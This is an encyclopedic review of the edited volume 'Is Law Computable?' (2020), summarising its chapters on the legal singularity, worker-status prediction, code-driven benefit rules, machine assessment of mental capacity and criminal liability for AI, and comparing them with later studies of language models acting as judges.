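# "Is Law Computable?" (2020), edited by Simon Deakin and Christopher Markou

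## How the book came about and the idea it opposes

*Is Law Computable? Critical Perspectives on Law and Artificial Intelligence* is a collection of eleven chapters, edited by Simon Deakin and Christopher Markou, on whether computers could take over the work of lawyers and judges, and what would happen to law if they did. Hart Publishing released it on 26 November 2020. A question is computable if a machine can work out the answer by following a finite series of steps, as it can with long division or the tax due on a known salary. Most of the contributors doubt that legal judgment as a whole is computable, and several would oppose leaving it to machines even if it were.

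The book's main target is the "legal singularity", a future in which data and prediction have removed nearly all uncertainty about what the law requires. Benjamin Alarie, a law professor at the University of Toronto and a legal technology entrepreneur, coined the term in 2016.

### From a Cambridge workshop to a book

In 2020 Deakin was a professor of law at Cambridge and was also attached to the university's Centre for Business Research. Deakin still holds both posts. Markou completed a Cambridge doctorate on law and artificial intelligence under Deakin's supervision in 2018, according to *Christopher Markou*, a later staff profile from Aston University. In 2020 Markou was a research fellow and lecturer in the Cambridge law faculty and directed a master's course on AI, law and society at King's College London, according to a description from that time by Cambridge's Trust & Technology Initiative.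 Markou now teaches at the University of Nottingham and still argues against the legal singularity, most recently in *Engineered Autopoiesis* (Markou, 2026).

The book grew out of a one-day workshop, "Lex Ex Machina" (roughly, "law from the machine"), at Jesus College, Cambridge, on 13 December 2019. Jesus College's announcement, *Lex Ex Machina* (2019), invited legal academics, scientists, policy makers, developers of legal software and civil society groups. Markou hosted the workshop and explained the thinking behind it in the Trust & Technology Initiative's *Lex Ex Machina*. Public debate about automated decisions had focused on whether the programs were biased or too opaque. Markou thought those worries legitimate, but he argued that people who discuss only them treat the spread of such systems as a set of technical problems and skip the earlier question of whether anyone should build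 them.

Three bodies supported the workshop: a public policy initiative at Cambridge, the legal database company LexisNexis, and ThoughtRiver, which sells software for reviewing contracts. In the first note to their introduction, *From Rule of Law to Legal Singularity*, Deakin and Markou (2020) thank the Leverhulme Trust and Britain's Economic and Social Research Council for funding their research. The council paid through a research centre on digital work and a joint British and Japanese programme on AI and society. The commercial sponsorship does not seem to have softened the editors' criticism. They accuse legal software firms of treating words like "reasonableness" as if they had one fixed meaning, and their example is contract analytics, ThoughtRiver's own business.

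Some of the book's material circulated before publication. Markou and Deakin posted their own chapter on SSRN, an online archive of working papers, in June 2019, six months before the workshop. Jennifer Cobbe put an essay on the theme of her chapter online the day after the workshop, and *Will the "Legal Singularity" Hollow Out Law's Normative Core?* (Weber, 2020) cited it while the book was still in production. The introduction, *Is Law Computable?* (Markou and Deakin, 2020), went onto SSRN in the spring. Its abstract, dated 30 April 2020, presents the whole volume and lists Giovanni Sartor among the contributors, but the finished book has no chapter by Sartor. That is a pity, because Sartor has spent a career building formal models of legal reasoning, and the collection lacks the perspective of someone who builds them.

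### What the volume contains

| | Chapter | Author | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | From Rule of Law to Legal Singularity | Simon Deakin and Christopher Markou | Introduction and history |
| 2 | Ex Machina Lex: Exploring the Limits of Legal Computability | Christopher Markou and Simon Deakin | Machine learning and the status of workers |
| 3 | Code-driven Law: Freezing the Future and Scaling the Past | Mireille Hildebrandt | Legal norms written as software |
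| 4 | Towards a Democratic Singularity? | John Morison | Government by data in place of politics |
| 5 | Legal Singularity and the Reflexivity of Law | Jennifer Cobbe | Whose interests legal AI serves |
| 6 | Artificial Intelligence and Legal Singularity | Roger Brownsword | Technology as a substitute for rules |
| 7 | Automated Systems and the Need for Change | Sylvie Delacroix | Moral change under automation |
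| 8 | Punishing Artificial Intelligence | Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch | Criminal liability for AI |
| 9 | Not a Single Singularity | Lyria Bennett Moses | Technical and legitimate limits of legal AI |
| 10 | The Law of Contested Concepts? | Dilan Thampapillai | Copyright |
| 11 | Capacitas Ex Machina | Christopher Markou and Lily Hands | Computerised tests of mental capacity |

A glossary with reading lists follows, about 25 pages long, for the students whom the editors hoped to reach alongside scholars and practising lawyers. (The introduction swaps two words in Hildebrandt's title, so that the past is frozen and the future scaled.) Alarie has no chapter, and nobody else in the volume defends the legal singularity. The collection presents one side of an argument, and the editors say openly that they wanted to push back against what they saw as sensational claims in legal scholarship.

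Frank Pasquale, an American law professor who had already argued against automating legal work in *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines* (Pasquale, 2019), wrote the foreword. In it, he worries that law might cease to be a distinct profession and be reduced to a branch of computer science. *Is Legal Knowledge Regressing (Thanks to AI)?* (Samuel, 2023) quotes the three questions he raises: whether current legal processes are computable, whether they should become more so, and whether computer scientists should build software, or even robots, that better imitate what lawyers now do.

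It helps to keep these questions apart, because a person can consistently answer no to one and yes to another. Someone might think that the present rules on welfare benefits are too vague for a machine to apply, but that parliament ought to rewrite them so that a machine could. Someone else might accept that a program could imitate a judge quite well and still not want anyone to write it. Samuel complains that Pasquale never specifies which law the questions are about. A reference to binding precedent suggests the common law of England and America, whereas jurists on the European continent had long considered the idea that law is close to mechanical.

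### Alarie's forecast

Alarie set out the idea in "The Path of the Law: Towards Legal Singularity", an article in the *University of Toronto Law Journal*. The idea rests on two trends that extend beyond law. People will measure and record more of what happens in the world, which Alarie calls "more data", and machines will get better at finding patterns in the records, which he calls "better inference". He expects both trends to continue through this century and end in the legal singularity.

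The standard illustration is the line between an employee and an independent contractor, which decides how a worker pays tax and what protection the worker has. Courts draw it by weighing facts such as who controls the work and who bears the risk of loss. The proposal, as Brownsword summarises it in *Law 3.0*, is to train a program on the reported decisions, use it to predict the outcomes of new cases, and eventually let it decide them. Each old case is coded as a list of facts with a result, and the program's numerical settings are adjusted until its outputs match the results. Fitting a program to many past examples in this way, so that it can classify or predict new ones, is called machine learning. Given the facts of a new case, the program returns a probability that a court would find that the worker is an employee.

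With more cases and better methods, fewer combinations of facts should produce predictions near fifty-fifty. At the limit, any set of agreed facts leads at once to a clear legal result, and the law is then, in Alarie's phrase, "functionally complete". Two parties could still dispute whether the driver owned the van, but once they had settled that, they could no longer dispute what follows in law. Weber describes the end state as a seamless, fully specified legal order that anyone could consult in real time by typing in the facts.

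Alarie grants that the sceptics will be right until events prove them wrong, which he regards as inevitable. This makes his forecast hard to test, because no setback before the end of the century counts against it.

Deakin and Markou object to the legal singularity mainly because they read it as a proposal to stop settling disputes by legal reasoning, in which a judge gives reasons that the loser can contest. They discuss it alongside the view of Eugene Volokh, an American law professor who argued in 2019 that if a machine reliably writes opinions that people find sound, they should accept it as a judge without asking how it arrives at them. The editors most want to protect the way a court reaches its decisions, which they consider part of what makes its power legitimate, and a test that looks only at the output ignores it.

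They are less consistent about what the singularity would require. On page 5 they note that Alarie does not treat artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine able to do any intellectual task a human can, as a necessary condition. On page 18 they derive the idea from Ray Kurzweil's technological singularity and describe machines that design ever better machines, set off an "intelligence explosion" and produce a superintelligence beyond human control. They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom, not Alarie, for that superintelligence. Part of the confusion may come from Alarie's remark that the future legal system will be "beyond the complete understanding of any person", but that is a modest claim, since no single person understands the whole of a modern tax code now.

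The page 5 version fits the two trends better, and both Brownsword and Weber explain the idea without any superintelligence. The other version still recurs. Jesus College advertised the workshop with a definition in which AI vastly outperforms human judges and lawyers, and in the editors' summary of Thampapillai's chapter a superhuman intelligence oversees the law. The choice of version affects which objections work. A critic can dismiss an intelligence explosion as speculation, but would find it much harder to dismiss a narrow program that is very good at forecasting tax cases, which is the version Alarie needs.

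### The editors' history, from Leibniz to machine learning

Deakin and Markou respond to the forecast by arguing that people have long wanted to calculate the law and that earlier attempts failed.

Deakin and Markou begin in the seventeenth century with Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, who took from Thomas Hobbes the idea that all reasoning is a kind of adding and subtracting. Leibniz wanted an alphabet of human ideas, with a prime number for each basic concept, so that compound concepts would be products of primes. If "animal" is 2 and "rational" is 3, then "human", a rational animal, is 6, and anyone can confirm that humans are rational by checking that 6 is divisible by 3. Leibniz imagined people settling disputes by sitting down to calculate who was right, and thought a few able men could finish the system in five years. He intended it for law, among other fields, and had tried the method on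 Roman law as early as 1669.

Samuel traces the mathematical view of law back before Leibniz, through the Roman law tradition. In the fourteenth century, the jurist Baldus helped to turn a list of maxims at the end of Justinian's *Digest* into founding principles. In the sixteenth, Matteo Gribaldi Mofa called such principles axioms, and Hugues Doneau then rearranged the whole body of law so that one could deduce individual rights from it. Leibniz built on their work. This history strengthens the editors' point that the ambition is old, but it also makes Leibniz look less like its inventor.

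The ambition took hold in America through Christopher Columbus Langdell, dean of Harvard Law School, whose casebook on contracts appeared in 1871. Langdell held that law was a science with a limited number of principles, which a scholar should extract from reported cases, as a naturalist works from specimens. Leibniz had instead drawn his axioms from existing law and natural law. Both held the view called legal formalism, that one can deduce right answers in law from a consistent set of rules and principles.

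Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a justice of the US Supreme Court, attacked the idea that law is a matter of logic, writing in 1881 that "The life of the law has not been logic: it has been experience." In "The Path of the Law" (1897), he proposed looking at law as a "bad man" would, someone with no morals who only wants to know whether the courts will make him pay. The legal realists, who followed Holmes, went further. Roscoe Pound mocked judges who applied precedents by rote, calling this "mechanical jurisprudence", and many realists came to think that written opinions mostly gave legal justifications for decisions reached on other grounds. John Dewey was more measured. He wrote in 1924 that how much certainty a rule can give is a matter of fact. It can give a lot where trade and custom are settled, but much less where invention keeps creating new relationships between people. This passage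 bears more directly on Alarie than any other the editors quote, because it turns the question into one about how fast society changes.

Computers revived the formalist hope. From the 1950s John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, worked on programs that would store human knowledge as logical statements and draw inferences from them. Legal expert systems, at their height in the 1970s and 1980s, applied this approach to law. Lawyers explained the rules, programmers wrote them out by hand as if-then statements, and the program applied them to the user's answers to reach a conclusion. It is easy to encode a rule that gives a pension to anyone over a set age with ten years of contributions, but harder to encode a rule that a landlord must carry out repairs within a reasonable time. The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had used the term "open texture" for the way legal language leaves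 some cases unsettled. His example was a ban on vehicles in a park, which plainly covers a car but may or may not cover roller skates.

The systems had some modest successes and then faded. Deakin and Markou say the technology was limited and people badly underestimated how hard the task was, but they think the deeper fault was to treat law's social purpose as irrelevant to its meaning. Experts also know more than they can put into words, so programmers could never get all of that knowledge from them.

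Machine learning doesn't need hand-written rules, since the program adjusts itself to examples. The editors mistakenly include IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, among brain-inspired systems that learn from data, alongside the later winners Watson, at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and AlphaGo, at Go. Deep Blue was a search program that examined around 200 million positions a second and scored them with a formula that engineers and chess masters had worked out largely by hand. Its win helps the editors' case, because hand-written rules and fast search could beat the best player alive at a game with fixed rules and a clear win, in the same period when hand-written rules were failing in law. That suggests the obstacle was the open wording of law more than any general weakness in the programming.

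They also claim that the newer legal software still rests on Leibniz and Langdell's assumption that law has a pure essence which mathematics can capture. This is the weakest part of the history. A program trained on past cases needs only regularities, not axioms, and a firm can sell one without holding any theory of what law is. They also suggest that because computers work in ones and zeros, every legal problem must come out as simply right or wrong. This does not follow, since a computer can store a probability of 0.7 in binary as easily as a yes.

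Other critics of legal AI place the new systems differently. Hildebrandt (2017), in *Law As Computation in the Era of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, associates the earlier wave with logic and the current one with a kind of machine experience. This makes Holmes's famous contrast between logic and experience awkward to apply, because the machines now have something like the experience he had in mind. Weber argues that those who predict the singularity are completing the realists' project of treating law as nothing more than systematic prediction, and Alarie does take his title from Holmes. On this reading, the realists' attack on formalism, which fills the middle of the editors' story, does little to undermine Alarie's position, since he can agree with most of it. Deakin and Markou make an objection that does apply to him, more briefly, near the end of the chapter. They argue that a program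 may forecast a ruling from surface facts such as the court's location and the judge's politics without doing any of the judge's work.

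## Can legal judgment be computed? Worker status, benefit rules and copyright

In the book's second chapter, *Ex Machina Lex* (Markou and Deakin, 2019), the editors test the idea of a legal singularity on its supporters' favoured example, the line between employees and independent contractors. They accept that many parts of legal reasoning follow steps a machine could take over, but deny that machine learning can do the rest, because courts remake legal categories as they sort cases into them.

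Much of a person's legal protection at work depends on whether they are classed as an employee or as self-employed. Davidov (2024), in *Using AI to Mitigate the Employee Misclassification Problem*, points out that underpaying an employee breaches one duty, while wrongly labelling them as self-employed breaches the whole of labour law as it applies to them. Markou and Deakin argue that economic and political pressures have moved the line between the two categories over time, and that automating the decision would hide the political choices in it. British employment law now has a third category, "worker", for people who get the minimum wage and paid holiday but no protection from unfair dismissal. A program trained to sort people into the two older categories would have no category for them.

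### How new disputes change the law

Markou and Deakin describe law as evolving roughly as species do. New disputes supply the variation, because people find ways of working that no earlier case covers. Courts select among the competing arguments, and appeal courts reverse some of those choices. Precedent retains the results, because later courts must follow earlier decisions or explain why they don't apply. Lobbying and academic criticism affect the law only once someone turns them into a statute, a pleading or a judgment.

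The underlying theory comes from the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who applied the biologists' term autopoiesis, or self-production, to society. An autopoietic system produces its own elements. In law, decisions arise from other legal decisions and refer back to them. In an earlier paper, *Law as Evolution, Evolution as Social Order*, Deakin says that the common law responds to signals from politics and the economy ("cognitive openness") while keeping its own way of operating ("operative closure"). For example, a new delivery app does not change employment law until a court or parliament deals with it in legal terms.

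This leads to the chapter's most interesting claim. As Markou restates it, the law generates the ground truth for its own classifications through the same process that applies them. Ground truth is the engineers' term for the set of right answers against which they check a program. A biopsy can supply the right answer for a program that looks for tumours in scans, but nothing outside the law can supply it for worker status.

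The claim still allows for prediction. Anyone who only wants to know how courts will rule can treat past rulings as the right answers, as tax software does. The problem arises when a program replaces the courts, because its own outputs then become the standard for checking it. But the claim goes too far if it means that a ruling can't be mistaken, since a court with the authority to settle a question may still settle it badly. Davidov's term "bogus self-employment" makes sense only if a working relationship has real features, such as dependence on one employer, that a label can misdescribe.

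### *Hall v Lorimer* as a prediction problem

The English tax case *Hall v Lorimer* (1992) is a good test of this. Ian Lorimer was a freelance vision mixer who switched between camera shots during television recordings. He worked for about twenty production companies, usually for a day at a time. The companies owned the equipment and fixed the time and place, and Lorimer had no share in a programme's profits. But he kept his own accounts, charged VAT and bore the loss if a client failed to pay. The tax authority argued that each booking was a short period of employment. The High Court held that Lorimer was self-employed, and the Court of Appeal agreed the following year.

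A programmer could turn these facts into features and give each a weight, which is positive if the feature points towards self-employment. The weights here are made up for illustration.

| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Works for many clients | +1.6 |
| Keeps own accounts and charges VAT | +0.8 |
| Bookings last about a day | +0.7 |
| Bears the loss if a client does not pay | +0.6 |
| Client owns the equipment | −0.9 |
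| Client fixes the time and place | −0.8 |
| No share in the programme's profits | −0.6 |

The weights add up to 1.4, which a standard formula, 1/(1 + e^−1.4), converts into a probability of about 0.80, so the program returns "80% self-employed". If the program is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 cases with that score end in a finding of self-employment. A tax adviser could reasonably tell Lorimer to fight the case.

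A judge could not decide the case on that figure alone, because it doesn't show whether Lorimer belongs with the eighty or the twenty. Somebody also had to choose the features and decide that chasing an unpaid invoice counts as bearing a loss. Somebody else must decide how high a probability justifies denying a person the protection of employment law, which depends on whether it is worse to deny that protection wrongly or to grant it wrongly. The losing side would also get a number instead of the reasons a court would give.

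The High Court judge, John Mummery, warned against running through a checklist. He said a court has to "paint a picture from the accumulation of detail", and that the overall effect may differ from the sum of the parts. The program above only adds up the parts. A more elaborate one could meet much of Mummery's objection by letting features interact, so that owning no equipment counts for less when the work lasts a day. Someone would still have to choose the cut-off and give the losing party reasons.

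### Correcting errors and stretching precedents

Programs like this one learn by correcting their mistakes. The court found for Lorimer, so the right output was 1 and the program was off by 0.2. With a learning rate of 0.1, training raises every weight in the table by 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.02, and the same case then scores 82%. In a network with many layers, engineers use backpropagation, which works back from the error to find how much each setting contributed to it. In *Evolutionary Interpretation* (Deakin and Markou, 2022), the editors compare this with the way law adapts to society over many cases. Markou likens it to appeals and repeated litigation, which correct earlier errors.

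They contrast it with stretching a precedent to cover new facts, which they call "forward-propagation". Markou credits that term to the 2022 paper, not to the book. The paper's abstract describes "prospective or forward-looking reasoning", which relies on the power of language to extend old cases to new situations. To engineers, forward propagation is the ordinary calculation from input to output, such as the one that took Lorimer's facts to 80%. A network does it every time it runs, and must do it before backpropagation can start. So Markou's accusation that supporters of the singularity want to perfect backpropagation and drop forward-propagation makes sense only if the terms have the meanings he gives them.

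The program and a judge could treat a courier who works through three delivery apps differently. The program adds 1.6 towards self-employment because the courier has several clients. A judge can ask why having many clients mattered in *Hall v Lorimer*. If it mattered because no single company controlled Lorimer's living, the judge might hold that three apps, each of which sets the price and can lock the courier out, don't give the courier the same independence. That ruling would both follow *Hall v Lorimer* and narrow it. Markou also cites the computer scientist Reuben Binns, who observes that a new precedent can overrule old ones, while a new data point is only added to the rest. The adjustment of 0.02 illustrates this difference, although engineers can remove overruled cases and retrain the program.

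Deakin and Markou thought in 2022 that machine learning was unlikely to capture this forward-looking reasoning well. That was a fair judgment of programs that worked from coded lists of facts, but it doesn't fit current language models. A language model in 2026 can read a new ruling, explain why Lorimer's clients mattered and draft the argument that distinguishes the courier, all without retraining. That argument still becomes law only if a court adopts it. The chapter's claims about who has authority to change the categories therefore hold up much better than its claims about which kinds of reasoning a machine can perform.

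### Binary machines and binary verdicts

Chapter 1 is wrong that binary machines force right-or-wrong answers, because binary digits can also encode degrees. For example, the string 11001100 represents 204 out of a maximum of 255, or exactly 0.8. Deakin and Markou allow earlier in the chapter that a computed judgment might be probabilistic.

They add that legal software is built on the assumption that law is "Turing Complete", meaning that it can carry out any computation a computer can. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever finish. If law were Turing-complete, this result would be a reason to doubt that every legal question has a computable answer, which would weaken the software firms' case.

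The demand for a yes-or-no answer comes mostly from law. Luhmann himself thought that law works with a single distinction, legal or illegal, and the court had to find Lorimer either employed or self-employed. Courts do deal in degrees elsewhere, for example when they cut an injured person's damages by a fifth because that person was careless. The editors' argument still holds in a narrower form. A judge turns a matter of degree into a verdict in the individual case and gives reasons, while a program applies a cut-off that its designers fixed before the case arose.

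### Language models given judges' cases

In *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025), two University of Chicago lawyers gave GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had already decided. They varied whether the file portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, and sympathy did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern. Posner and Saran called the model a formalist, and none of the prompts they tried made it decide more like a judge.

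A Washington Post article, excerpted in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, suggested that the result shows either how fallible or how wise judges are. The result is also awkward for Alarie, because the legal singularity needs both better prediction of courts and better application of law, and these can conflict. A program that followed precedent would forecast these judges badly, since an accurate forecast would have to account for their tendency to favor sympathetic defendants.

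*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared several models with judges on criminal sentencing. The researchers admitted that nobody knows the correct sentence, so they used the judges' average as a benchmark. Every model came closer to that average than the judges did. They concluded that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately than people.

The result is good evidence of consistency, but the conclusion about accuracy does not follow. Suppose three judges give two, four and six years, and a model gives four and a half. The model is half a year from the average of four, closer than the judges are on average. But if the just sentence was two years, the model is wrong by two and a half years and the judges by an average of two. Markou and Deakin's point about ground truth applies here, because the researchers had to take their standard from the people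 they were testing.

In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), Posner and Saran say that AI should support human judgment rather than try to replicate all of it. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner later told an audience there that language models were unlikely to replace judges any time soon.

### Benefit rules written as code

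The main worry in *Code-Driven Law* (Hildebrandt, 2020), chapter 3 of the book, is software that enforces rules before any judge is involved. Hildebrandt calls ordinary law text-driven because people write it in natural language, so others must interpret it and can contest the interpretation. Data-driven law uses predictions from past decisions, as the Lorimer program does. COHUBICOL, Hildebrandt's research project, traces this kind of prediction back to 1974. Code-driven law consists of legal norms written as computer code, which often enforces itself.

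The two can combine, as in a system that stops benefit payments to anyone it flags as a probable fraudster. Engineers first train a program on past cases to find which facts, such as spending habits, tend to go with fraud. The agency then uses it to estimate the probability of fraud for each current claimant. Hildebrandt focuses on the next step, where the code stops payment if the probability is above a threshold that someone set in advance. She cites a news report on a faulty Swedish system that halted payments to up to 70,000 unemployed people.

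Hildebrandt writes that code-driven law folds "enactment, interpretation and application into one stroke". Suppose the code stops benefit payments after any undeclared deposit above £500, and a claimant's brother sends £600 to replace a boiler. An official applying a written rule about "income" could ask whether such a gift counts. With the code, the claimant can argue about the meaning of "income" only after the payments have stopped, when they may already be behind on the rent.

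She calls this freezing the future, because programmers must decide in advance what each term covers and can't foresee every circumstance. They can add exceptions for gifts and loans, but there will always be more to add. Machine learning doesn't remove the problem, because it assumes that future cases will resemble past ones, and someone must still specify what happens at each score. People also change their behaviour in response to predictions, which is a direct reply to Alarie's faith in more data. Claimants who learn about the £500 trigger, for example, will ask their relatives for cash, and the old data will no longer describe them.

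Some of the rigidity comes from the rule, not the code. A statute that denies a benefit to anyone with more than £16,000 in savings is just as strict on paper. But a claimant can tell a tribunal that the money belongs to a disabled sister and so is not the claimant's "savings", and the tribunal can accept an argument the drafters never considered. Language models also weaken Hildebrandt's premise, since one could classify the deposit as a gift based on the brother's message about the boiler. The claimant would still need somewhere to appeal if the model got it wrong.

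As a remedy, Hildebrandt proposes "legal protection by design", which begins by asking how a system affects people's rights and then builds safeguards into it. This differs from "legal by design", which means building software so that users automatically comply with whatever the rules are. At a minimum, people need an effective appeal against an automated decision, a meaningful explanation of the system's logic, a legal justification from whoever uses it, and access to an independent court. For example, "Your deposits exceeded £500" explains why the software stopped a payment, but the agency must also justify the decision by showing that the law allowed it. In a benefits office, the safeguards could include paying the claimant until an official has reviewed the flag. Hildebrandt says little in the chapter about what these safeguards would cost or how much fraud they would let through.

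Hildebrandt concludes that law is not computable "in any final sense", because people can compute the same text in different ways, with different results for those subject to it. This claim is weaker than it sounds, since she accepts that each version is computable. She insists that the public and the courts, not software developers, should choose between them.

### Which laws can be coded

In chapter 9, Lyria Bennett Moses also separates ability from permission. As Deakin and Markou summarise the chapter, she plots progress along three axes: what legal AI can do now, what it could become able to do, and what it may legitimately do. Progress on each will come in bursts and stalls, so she doesn't expect a straight path to a legal singularity. The first two axes are hard to keep apart, since a future capability becomes a present one once somebody builds it. The third is more useful, because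 even the enormous improvement in models since 2020 does not by itself entitle a government to let them decide cases.

Bennett Moses finds that programmers can most easily code statutes that contain a calculation or a fairly simple decision rule, such as a payment of £100 a week plus £20 for each child. Even in that example, somebody must decide whether a child who spends half the week with each parent counts. She also warns that governments keen on automation may start drafting laws to suit the software. Terms such as "reasonable" let courts adapt old statutes to new conditions, so removing them to make a law easier to compute would also make it go out of date sooner.

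### Fair use and AI training

In chapter 10, Dilan Thampapillai discusses copyright, where much of the law consists of contestable terms. US courts decide whether unauthorised copying is "fair use" by weighing four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market. Thampapillai argues that copyright keeps its legitimacy because it serves readers, critics and later authors as well as owners, and that judges need contestable concepts to balance these groups' interests. In his view, the legal singularity assumes perfect enforcement of rights, which would destroy the flexibility those concepts give judges.

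It is reasonable to fear perfect enforcement, because a filter that blocks every upload containing a protected song will also block a parody that a court would have allowed. But Alarie's functionally complete law requires certainty about what the law is, not perfect enforcement, and a legal system could be certain that parodies are lawful. Thampapillai makes a stronger argument when he says the concepts carry values that no amount of data can straightforwardly supply.

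American litigation over AI training shows the difficulty. In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled, two days apart, that Anthropic and Meta had made fair use of books by training language models on them. The judges disagreed about the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market for the original work. William Alsup, in the Anthropic case, compared competition from AI-written books to competition from schoolchildren who have learned to write well, and thought copyright law did not protect against it. Vince Chhabria, in the Meta case, rejected the comparison. He thought that large numbers of machine-written books could ruin the market for human ones and make such training illegal in many cases, but that the plaintiffs had brought too little evidence of this. In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (February 2025), a federal court in Delaware had already rejected a fair use defence from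 ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on a rival's case summaries. Judge Stephanos Bibas noted that the case did not involve generative AI, so the ruling left the question about language models open.

Alarie could reply that a higher court will eventually settle the matter and reduce the uncertainty, and that may well happen. But although Alsup and Chhabria agreed that the companies had copied the books and why they had done so, they disagreed about whether competition from a machine is a harm that copyright should prevent. They could not find the answer in older fair use cases, because those courts had never had to consider a machine that could write a book.

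## Should machines decide? Mental capacity, crimes by AI and government by data

The other six chapters are less about whether a machine could reach the right legal answer than about what would happen to people and institutions if governments let it decide. Chapter 11, by Markou and Lily Hands, covers the most personal decision, whether a patient has the mental capacity to refuse treatment. In England and Wales, an adult with mental capacity can refuse treatment for a physical illness for any reason or none, even if the refusal will kill them, and a doctor who treats them anyway commits battery. If the patient lacks capacity, the doctor can give whatever treatment is in the patient's best interests.

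### The test for mental capacity

The Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that every adult has capacity. A person lacks it for a particular decision if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to do any one of four things: understand the relevant information, retain it for long enough to decide, use or weigh it, and communicate the decision. Nobody may conclude that a person lacks capacity merely because the decision is unwise.

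An older case, *Re C*, helped shape this test. In 1993 a 68-year-old man with paranoid schizophrenia, known as C, developed gangrene in his foot while living in Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital. A surgeon advised amputation below the knee and put C's chance of surviving without it at 15%. C refused. He also wrongly believed that he had had a great international career as a doctor.

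| Step | Question in C's case | What a machine would have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Understand | Does C know that the gangrene could kill him? | Which facts matter, and whether C grasps them or only repeats them |
| Retain | Can C recall the advice for long enough to decide? | Very little, since it can compare his answers |
| Use or weigh | Does C take the risk of death into account? | Whether the delusion has pushed the surgeon's warning aside, or C accepts the risk |
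| Communicate | Can C make his refusal known? | Almost nothing here, but a lot if a patient can only blink |

The judge, Mathew Thorpe, found that C had capacity and ordered the hospital not to amputate without his consent. *Reasonableness in Capacity Law* (2023) discusses *NHS Trust v Ms T* (2004), in which a woman refused blood transfusions because she believed that her blood was evil, and the court held that she lacked capacity. In a program's list of facts, both would be psychiatric patients with a strange belief who refused treatment that might save their life. The judges had to decide whether the belief caused the refusal, so "use or weigh" would be the hardest step to automate.

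Past findings would also make poor training data. Doctors seldom question the capacity of a patient who agrees with them, so most of the recorded cases would involve refusals. A program could easily learn to treat the refusal itself as a sign of incapacity, which comes close to what the Act forbids. Doctors can make the same mistake, but a patient's lawyer can question them about it in court.

Human assessors also find capacity hard to judge for some decisions. They normally describe the options, such as two treatments or two places to live, and check what the person makes of them. According to the slides *Capacity decisions to end ones own life and the Terminally Ill Adults* (Mental Capacity Law and Policy, 2025), this method fails when someone is deciding whether to end their life, because nobody can describe what it is like not to be alive. A machine could not learn the right method for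 this decision from human assessors, because they don't have one.

### Not feasible, or not acceptable?

In *Capacitas Ex Machina*, Markou and Hands (2020) examine several technologies that might assess mental capacity: expert systems for psychiatric diagnosis, brain scans, and software that infers a person's mental state from signals such as face and voice. They argue that machine assessment was not technically feasible, at least for the time being. They also argue that it should be a "red line" whatever machines can do, because capacity should be "assessed and imputed by members of that community", meaning the patient's own.

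The feasibility claim is out of date. A language model in 2026 can ask C to explain the surgeon's advice in his own words, question him about his supposed medical career and write out reasons for a conclusion. Researchers could test whether it would do so as reliably as an experienced psychiatrist, but they would again lack an independent ground truth, since the only right answers available come from doctors and courts. Knight, in *Book Review*, quotes the chapter as saying that judges in these cases apply "a fundamentally imprecise concept to subjective evidence" while balancing autonomy against ethics and public policy.

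Markou and Hands draw on Joseph Weizenbaum for the red line. He was the computer scientist who wrote ELIZA, a simple 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist, and he was alarmed that people confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that computers ought not to do some things even if they can. Markou and Hands add that a machine would judge people within "a social reality it cannot access", but that is another claim about ability, and better machines could weaken it.

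Their point about community is stronger. A judge who finds a patient incapable must defend the finding to other people, and could also fall ill and be subject to the same rule. No program is in that position, however well it conducts an interview. But suppose doctors wrongly overrode ten patients in every hundred and a program only two. Eight more patients in every hundred would then lose control of their own bodies so that a member of the community could make the decision, and they would have good reason to ask why.

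The line is also hard to draw in practice, because Markou and Hands do not want to exclude computers entirely. A machine that helps a patient communicate seems harmless. In 2010 researchers reported that a man whom doctors had thought unaware answered yes-or-no questions in a brain scanner by imagining playing tennis for one answer and walking around his home for the other. The scanner relayed his answers without assessing them. A program that gives a doctor an 82% probability that C lacks capacity is more troubling, because the doctor still signs the form but may simply adopt the number.

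### Punishing AI

Chapter 8 turns from machines that judge people to people who might want to judge a machine. In 2015 Swiss police seized Random Darknet Shopper, a program that spent $100 in bitcoin a week on an online black market as part of an art project. It had bought ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, the law review version of the chapter, think that case fairly simple, because prosecutors could have charged the people who supplied the money and hosted the exhibition. (The police gave everything back except the ecstasy.)

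In their harder, hypothetical case, Harvard uses a program to buy class materials for new students. The program learns from students' online discussions of engineering projects to order radioactive material, and has it delivered to student housing, where people die. Nobody who built, bought or used the program meant any harm or could reasonably have foreseen it.

Abbott and Sarch define a Hard AI Crime as a case in which a machine does something that would be a crime if a person did it, and no identifiable person acted with criminal culpability. They leave out cases where a guilty person exists but the police can't find them, as with the anonymous author of a computer virus, because that problem is not specific to AI. They concentrate on two situations. In the first, so many people contributed to a program, over so long a time, that a court could not sort out who did what. In the second,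 several people were each slightly careless, in ways that the criminal law has good reason not to punish, and their mistakes combined to cause serious harm.

Courts can already convict a company, which has no mind of its own, by attributing to it the mental state of an employee who was doing their job and acting for the company's benefit. Sceptics argue that there are guilty people behind every guilty company, so the state should prosecute them instead. Abbott and Sarch answer that this would mean criminalising every lapse of attention and every case of misplaced priorities, and letting the police search for them. They would rather accept that an organisation can sometimes be guilty when no individual in it is guilty enough to punish.

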